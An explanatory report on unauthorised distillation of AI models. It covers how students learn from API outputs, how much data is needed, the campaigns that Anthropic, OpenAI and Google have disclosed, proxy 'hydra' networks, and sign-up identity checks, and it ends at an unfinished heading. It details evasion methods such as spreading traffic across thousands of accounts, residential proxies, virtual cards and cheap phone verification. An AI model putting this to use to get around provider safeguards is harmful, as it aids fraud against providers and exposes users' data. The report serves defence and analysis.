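# Detecting and preventing bulk extraction of language model outputs through fraudulent accounts

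## How a model's outputs can train another model

The companies behind the most capable large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers can buy that access, or get it under a false name, then collect hundreds of thousands of answers and train their own model on them. This training method, called distillation, is common and useful, but providers' terms generally forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Some developers do so anyway through fraudulent accounts, which are opened or held under a false identity, with stolen credentials or in breach of regional limits. Providers' defences range from identity checks at sign-up to statistical patterns in the text itself. How well these defences can work depends on how distillation works and how little data it needs.

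Bulk collection usually runs through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. The customer opens an account with contact details and a means of payment. The provider then issues an API key, a long secret string that the customer's program attaches to every request so that the provider can bill the right account. The provider cannot tell from the key alone who is using it, so a stolen key also works. Providers measure text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes one at a time. A request and its answer are together called an exchange.

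Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, on the way to the answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that traces are especially valuable for training because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Providers now tend to hide or summarise them.

### What the student learns from

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word once had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked with image and speech classifiers, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible classes. For a language model, these would be the probabilities of every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation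 really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that an API, which gives customers text, does not expose enough information for this.

Text turns out to be enough. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q for the probability that the student assigns to each of them. Training lowers the sum

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the student would have found the teacher's answer likely. Each token is one random draw from the teacher's distribution. Averaged over many draws, the sum equals the cross-entropy between the two models' distributions, essentially the quantity that the 2015 method lowers directly. So the extractor (whoever collects the outputs in bulk) gets a noisier version of the same signal and can make up for some of the noise with volume.

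Training a new model on another model's outputs has a different aim from recovering the other model's parameters, the numbers set during its training. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Florian Tramèr and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers could recover the parameters of simple models. Logistic regression, for example, turns d input numbers x into a probability p by the rule log(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b. If the API returns p, each query gives one linear equation in the d weights w and the constant b, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to determine them all.

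Someone distilling a language model never reaches a point where the copy is complete, and doesn't need to. The student model can have a different design from the teacher and be a fraction of its size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, starting from models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A defence that halves the number of outputs an extractor collects therefore still lets them train a student, though probably a worse one.

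### The steps

An extractor first needs prompts to send to the model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a public training set from model outputs. They compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, some written by people on forums and some by other models. Using only the one or two best sources gave better results than mixing eight or sixteen. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that getting the prompts is often the hardest part.

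A script then sends the prompts and stores the answers. Guha and colleagues found that asking the same question repeatedly could make a source yield at least sixteen times as many examples, and that the larger set brought significant gains. At sixteen answers each, 75,000 questions give 1.2 million examples.

At the filtering stage, picking the right questions seems to matter more than checking the answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini for 59,029 questions and cut them down to 1,000. They removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, dropped questions that two smaller models could already solve, and sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples did clearly worse. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the selected answers correct,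 but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none gave a significant improvement.

Fine-tuning, the continued training of an existing model on the new examples, takes relatively little computation. DeepSeek made two to three passes over its data. The s1 team needed 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

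Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. A short script can score arithmetic, but judging whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language takes a capable grader, and the teacher can serve as one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports requests that had its model Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists such grading as one of the four main uses of a teacher, along with writing new data, supplying reasoning traces and cleaning data that the extractor already has.

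Lambert doubts that grading matters much. He argues that graders in reinforcement learning are unreliable, that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders, and that the samples Anthropic described were few. His stronger argument seems to be that in reinforcement learning the student has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, and the teacher's text cannot replace them. Cleaning is harder to dismiss. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to one developer, most of them for cleaning outputs already harvested. A defence that looks only for question-and-answer exchanges would miss that traffic.

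### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

The procedure above is also used with permission. Providers distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI has offered customers tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute used it in building its open model Olmo 3. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, treats distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive open-source licence.

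Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaches the provider's terms. Companies and agencies also call it illicit, adversarial or malicious, and their definitions differ. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. CNAS's definition covers only extraction for a foreign adversary. Neither definition covers an academic group that trains a small model on API outputs in breach of the terms. Interconnects recounts that American researchers worried about this in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider ever acted on it. These cases differ in who is asking and what they do with the answers, and the provider sees neither directly.

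### How many exchanges it takes

How early a defence has to act depends on this number. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several student models with 32 billion parameters each. The scores are percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a competition mathematics exam with 30 problems), MATH500 (500 further competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions).

| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
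|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1 | none | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on a thousand examples nearly doubled the mathematics score. Training on all 59,000 instead of the chosen 1,000 solved only one more problem out of 30, a difference that could be chance. Training on 800,000 did raise the score further, but the students differ in more than the size of their data. Two students trained on different sets of 17,000 examples scored twenty points apart on AIME.

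Gemini answered all 59,029 questions before the team chose 1,000 of them, based partly on the length of Gemini's traces. Anyone monitoring the traffic would therefore have counted about 59,000 exchanges rather than 1,000.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples only activated this ability. If so, the low number applies to abilities the student already partly has. Smaller students trained for broader skill have used many more examples. Guha and colleagues needed 1.2 million to bring a 7-billion-parameter student to 53% on the 2025 exam. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 38%. Lambert estimates that the usual fine-tuning set in 2026 has around a million prompts.

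The number of exchanges also doesn't show how long they were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the volume behind Anthropic's February disclosures. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion tokens, which would be 800,000 to 2 million exchanges at that length. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 6.4 billion tokens for DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data, or roughly 260,000 to 640,000 exchanges. On that basis, Lambert dismissed the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek as barely a serious experiment. Given the s1 result, that judgment was a little hasty, at least for a narrow skill.

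Anthropic states that its own research found significant gains from distillation in agentic work (long tasks carried out with tools), coding, data analysis and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. It does not give the number of exchanges, identify the student model or report test scores. The campaigns it describes range from about 400,000 exchanges to over 151 million, so "fewer" could refer to a very wide range of quantities. The claim is consistent with published training sets, which suggest tens of thousands of exchanges for a noticeable gain in a narrow domain and near a million for a full fine-tuning set, but it does not narrow that range.

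An extractor can collect a useful data set quickly. At the peak rate Anthropic reports for the largest campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 59,000 exchanges takes under half an hour and collecting 800,000 takes about six and a half hours. A detector that needs a week of history will catch the extractor only after it has collected enough data to be useful. Such a detector can still be worth having, because extractors come back for each new teacher model and each new skill.

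A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Guha and colleagues trained better student models on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on the same tests. Both are open models that anyone can run without an account. Blocking an extractor from one provider's API removes one source among several, and it hinders the extractor most where that provider's model is far ahead.

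### Why one extractor holds many accounts

Some extractors cannot open an account under their real identity. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a developer in Beijing who wants Claude's answers has to pose as someone else. Many of these extractors use a proxy network, a service that resells access through a pool of accounts it controls.

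Extractors also use many accounts because providers cap how much each one may send in a given period. Anthropic saw accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which it interpreted as load balancing meant to raise throughput, improve reliability, and avoid detection. Spreading requests helps avoid detection because it keeps each account's volume low. If 800,000 exchanges are spread evenly over 3,500 accounts, about the number behind that peak day, each account sends fewer than 230, which a busy programmer can send in a day or two.

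Using thousands of accounts also limits the effect of bans. Banning an extractor's only account ends the collection, but banning one of thousands removes a fraction of a percent of capacity until a replacement opens. The extractor may also hold a second pool of accounts in reserve. A provider therefore has to find the whole campaign, meaning all the extraction by one actor across all its accounts.

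### Measuring a detector

Any system that flags accounts misses some fraudulent ones and wrongly flags some legitimate ones. How much these mistakes matter depends on three rates. The true positive rate is the share of fraudulent accounts that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are fraudulent.

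People tend to forget the last one. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. (The figures are invented.) A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% sounds good. It flags 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about eleven out of every twelve flagged accounts belong to honest customers. In general, with true positive rate T, false positive rate F and base rate b, the share of flags that are correct is

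T·b / (T·b + F·(1−b)).

When fraud is rare, the share of flagged accounts that are actually fraudulent depends mostly on the false positive rate. Cutting that rate to 0.01% raises the share to 90%, while raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% barely changes it.

It also matters whether an error rate is measured per account or per request. If a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate requests and its errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a day has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once on any given day. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would soon lose its highest-volume customers.

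Those false flags would fall most heavily on researchers and developers whose honest work resembles extraction. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every extraction method on its list also has benign uses, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or using a model to grade other models' answers. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping the products easy to use, and a provider faces that trade-off wherever it sets the threshold.

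## The campaigns disclosed so far and the proxy networks behind them

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on extraction from their own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name a culprit, referring instead to private companies and researchers around the world. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

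On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators to accuse a fourth developer, Alibaba. Anthropic put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, which draws on a copy of the letter. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* gives the campaign's dates. In September Anthropic published a much higher count for Alibaba and added campaigns by Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) and Xiaomi. The latest disclosure was OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* repeats OpenAI's counts.

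| Accuser | Alleged actor | Dates of activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | none named | not given | over 100,000 prompts | not given | Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 | Claude's reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
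| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds | tool use, coding, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 | coding and tool use |
| Anthropic's June letter, in Business Today | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | software engineering, long tasks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
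| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces, mostly Opus |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not given | reasoning traces of Opus |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces of Opus 4.8, cleaning, grading |
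| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | answers to saved coding sessions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | a "core cluster" linked to Moonshot | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 users, in a cluster of over 15,000 | hidden reasoning |

Adding up the rows would count some traffic twice, because Anthropic's June letter and its September report both cover May and early June. The letter's figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, comes to about 640,000 a day. Even if the September count includes all of these exchanges, it has another 122 million. If those all date from 6 June to the end of July, they come to about 2.2 million a day. So either the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic had reported it to the Senate, or the June count missed a lot of traffic. DeepSeek's figure grew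 even more, from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Better detection could also explain part of that growth.

The providers also count different things. Anthropic counts all the exchanges it attributes to an actor, while OpenAI's figure of 16,000 covers only the requests that matched one extraction pattern on two days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI called these attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI also didn't say which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

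A large number of exchanges doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of training data either. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the February campaigns, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. Alibaba probably trained on far less. A model working on a programming task typically receives a new request after every step, with the conversation so far attached, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges that mostly repeat each other. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts exchanges.

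### How a proxy network makes money

Most of the traffic that Anthropic describes came through proxy networks. These networks would exist without distillation, because people and companies in China also want the leading American models for ordinary work. According to Anthropic, the operators pay for accounts with fake or stolen cards and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In a criminal case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen key for roughly three weeks.

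Subscriptions are another source of cheap access. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI write in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams. A subscription costs a flat monthly fee, while the API charges by the token, so a team that uses one subscription heavily can get answers at a fraction of the API price.

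Customers send their requests to the proxy network, which forwards each one through an account in its pool and passes back the answer. The provider sees an account and an internet connection that don't belong to the customer. One pool that served Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts. It used virtual cards for payment and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from households. Most of the 5,380 accounts that served Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

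Networks also spread their traffic over different sellers of the same model, so each seller sees only its own share of a campaign. Developers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through third-party cloud platforms, and companies called aggregators offer many providers' models through a single connection. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that aggregators automatically obscure the data that would identify a user, and that extractors' software switches routes when a provider blocks one.

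Anthropic calls these proxy networks "hydra clusters" because they easily replace banned accounts. The largest it describes ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Proxy networks serve other customers besides the extractor. The 20,000-account network, for example, mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In a case Anthropic investigated because of biological risks, a reseller had opened an account with a randomly generated email address and used it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A Chinese studio that used Claude to play most of the people on its fake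 dating apps also got its access from resellers. These customers bring in revenue, and their requests make the extraction harder to detect.

Competing developers can use the same pool of accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's replacement pool were also forwarding requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Taking down such a network hurts several extractors at once, but the provider can't tell from an account's network alone which developer sent a given request.

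### The trade in saved transcripts

Every request and answer passes through the proxy network's servers, so the operator can keep a copy and sell it. Anthropic reports that operators often do this without their users' knowledge. Applications and routing services that sit between a user and a model can do the same.

Anthropic found that the training data of SenseTime, another Chinese developer, included transcripts bought from outside vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. SenseTime needed no fraudulent accounts to get this data. The requests came from real people asking their own questions, so they would not have looked like extraction when they arrived. Banning an intermediary's accounts later does not recover the transcripts. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts SenseTime bought, so the table above leaves them out.

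According to Anthropic, MiniMax built its own proxy network. A shell company with no disclosed connection to MiniMax sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set up the service to harvest exchanges. The product list is weak evidence by itself, since any reseller in China would offer models that its customers can't buy elsewhere. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, but a developer might also hide its ownership of a profitable business that breaks other companies' terms. Anthropic doesn't report finding exchanges from the service in MiniMax's training data.

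### Forwarding customers' requests to Claude

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also got prompts from their own customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently sent requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six per account per day, and nearly all of them went to Opus. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, then ran them through a separate process to recover Claude's reasoning.

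DeepSeek's software checked incoming requests for text that identifies coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged the users of those tools, and forwarded some of their requests to Opus. People who use these tools tend to send long, realistic programming tasks, which are hard to invent.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions, and later replayed them to Claude. It had offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro and then extended it. Most of the replayed traffic began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the trial to gather prompts, but companies often launch products with free trials, and the timing fits both explanations.

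Forwarding avoids what Lambert considers the hardest step in distillation, finding good prompts. Moonshot's version also gave the customer a better answer than Kimi might have produced. Forwarded requests are about the hardest kind to identify as extraction, because real users wrote them for real purposes.

This compromised the customers' privacy. A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded camera surveillance records about one person to what the user thought was Kimi. An IT worker handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry exposed live database credentials through DeepSeek. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware.

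People who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during that period may have been measuring Claude some of the time.

### The US advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI make broader accusations than any provider. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. Their advisory includes no logs, account data or counts for individual campaigns, so outsiders can check few details other than the lists of models the agencies say each company distilled.

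The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but this list doesn't fit the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of these could have contributed to the original R1, and the last three came out after the stated period ended. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" (no model has exactly that name) existed when R1 was released.

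Most of the list becomes plausible if "R1 and V3" includes the updates DeepSeek released during 2025: a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Only the end date would then be wrong. Perhaps someone made a drafting error by merging findings from different periods into one list, but that would still leave the advisory's most consequential claim without support. The original R1 was the model that alarmed American companies and investors, and its strength was reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't write reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that was available before R1, is the obvious candidate for a source, but it isn't on the list.

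Other lists have similar problems. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so this claim too can only refer to a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI had shut down more than a year before the campaign supposedly began.

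The most important claim for 2026 is that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, made the same accusation in July, citing information held by the US government, as the Russian outlet The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot would have had little time to do this. Business Today reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide in mid-June after the US Commerce Department restricted it, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. But at the rates in the table, an extractor can collect a fine-tuning set in hours, so a short period of access could have been enough.

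Anthropic's findings fit poorly with the government's claim that K3 learned from Fable 5. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case up to August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models. It describes Zhipu as trying Fable, then giving up and going back to an older Opus model. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but until one of them explains the difference, the claim rests on the government's word.

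### Weighing the accusations

The accusation against each company consists of several claims, each with weaker evidence than the last. There is fairly good evidence that large numbers of fraudulent accounts sent repetitive requests that looked like extraction. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar account networks, and they gain little by inventing fraud on their own platforms. It is harder to identify the developer behind the accounts, harder still to show that the developer trained a particular model on the answers, and hardest to show that those answers explain the model's performance.

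In February, Anthropic attributed campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and sightings by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be persuasive if accurate, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records.

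Some of the September findings describe work inside the developers' own systems, such as which Qwen versions Alibaba trained on the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't say how it knows this. One likely explanation is that the engineers used Claude for that work too. Anthropic reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments. Any code and plans they sent to Claude would have appeared in Anthropic's records.

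OpenAI's attribution is much thinner. The company wrote that it couldn't tell whether all the operators were one actor, and it linked only a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide any "for security reasons". Withholding the evidence is sensible because an extractor who learns which signals exposed it will change them, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim.

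The evidence for an October report is even weaker. The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their newest models heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

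### Evidence that doesn't come from the accusers

Chinese researchers have themselves described distilling American models. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company filings and government documents, and the results appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. An Alibaba team used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents show that the practice is common and that people didn't feel the need to hide it. But they describe thousands of examples rather than millions, and they don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

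The same documents bear on the agencies' claim about the Chinese government. Reuters found official policies that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. Developers have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which suggests that officials know about the practice but do not necessarily direct it.

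Soon after Kimi K3's release, a screenshot circulated in which the model identified itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did so in a significant share of them. This probably means that text written by Claude got into K3's training data, but it doesn't show how. Moonshot could have harvested the text through fraudulent accounts, bought it, or collected it from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. If Moonshot was still forwarding requests at the time, some of the replies could also have come from Claude itself. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's parameters on 27 July. Running the model on one's own computers rules out forwarding, but not the other explanations.

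### The denials and the dispute over how much distillation explains

Moonshot denied in July that it had built K3 by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter. The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless, but its private position seems softer. A US official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, but made no commitments.

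Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers objected to the K3 accusation in particular, citing the lack of evidence for distillation and, in some cases, the model's technical innovations. A developer can design a better model and also train it on the outputs of someone else's model, so the innovations don't rule out distillation. They are a stronger objection to the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

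The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the developers valued the answers, but not how much worse their models would be without them. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the harvested data, which only the developers could do. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered measurements. The official's view isn't absurd, since a few thousand examples can quickly raise a student model's scores in a narrow field, but the evidence so far falls well short of showing that distillation is the main reason.

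The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its June letter, sent the day before a Senate hearing, asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip rules, penalise the Chinese developers, and make it easier for American companies to share information about attacks. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. These interests are a reason to want someone other than the accuser to examine the logs, though they don't make the figures false. No independent examination is public.

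Anthropic has also been accused of hypocrisy. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covers the June letter alongside the copyright cases against Anthropic. Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO are suing in two of the cases, one of which covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. BMG has brought a third. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied lyrics without a licence and used them to train Claude. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, the rule in American law that permits some copying without permission.

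A company that defends training on other people's text without permission has a weaker case for calling it theft when others train on its model's outputs. But opening accounts with stolen cards or using other customers' API keys is fraud, whatever a court decides about training data. A provider can act on that fraud without proving what anyone did with the outputs.

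## Checking who opens an account

Providers can first try to stop this fraud at sign-up by asking new customers to prove who they are. Banks call such checks know-your-customer, or KYC. The American agencies behind the September advisory recommend stronger identity verification, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Identity checks can't show what a customer will later do with the model's answers, but they can make false identities harder to use and each account more expensive, which matters a lot to someone who needs thousands of accounts.

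### Email addresses and phone numbers

Confirming an email address shows only that the person signing up can read messages sent there. Addresses are free, and some services generate disposable ones automatically. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an AI video company whose free trial drew over 105,000 fraudulent sign-up attempts in a month from 251 IP addresses. The attackers used disposable email domains and popular Chinese mail services. They averaged about 420 attempts per IP address, so a cap on sign-ups per IP address would have stopped nearly all of them. A cap would have done less against Alibaba's accounts, which also used disposable email addresses but connected through residential proxies.

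A provider can require a phone number, which at least costs money. The provider texts a code to the number, and the customer types it in to show that they can receive messages there. The provider can also refuse a number that already has an account. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer asks for a phone number when someone opens an account or uses ChatGPT. It asks before issuing a customer's first API key, but not for later keys.

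Fraudsters can get past a phone check by paying a seller to receive the code for them. Researchers at Cambridge track what sellers charge for this on more than 500 platforms, in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), their paper in Science, analyses a year of this data. The average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. COTSI's *Methodology* includes OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

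Some of these verifications don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Companies can buy virtual numbers by the thousand, but many platforms recognise and block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other consumer's. If the seller charges for failed attempts, a 21% success rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive as it would be if every attempt succeeded.

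A provider can therefore raise the price a little by refusing virtual numbers. Photo ID rules and expensive SIM cards keep prices high in Japan and Australia, though even the Japanese price is less than $5. The provider gains less from these, because an extractor can pick a number from a cheaper country.

### Payment cards and location

A payment card suggests that the provider will get paid and links the account to a name and billing address. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that Anthropic requires a phone number, a card issued outside China and a matching billing address. But with virtual cards, one person can pay for each account with a different card number. A stolen card belongs to a real person with a real address, so it can work until that person disputes the charge. Qian notes that operators get accounts at almost no cost by using stolen cards, though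 she found it hard to tell how common these cards are.

Providers also estimate a customer's location from the IP address, but a customer who connects through a VPN (a service that reroutes internet traffic) can appear to be in another country. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. Qian suspects that many of these users are in China, though Singapore's wealth and large technology industry might explain part of the usage. She writes that she uses Claude from mainland China through a Singapore VPN and has not triggered an identity check.

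### Identity documents and live face checks

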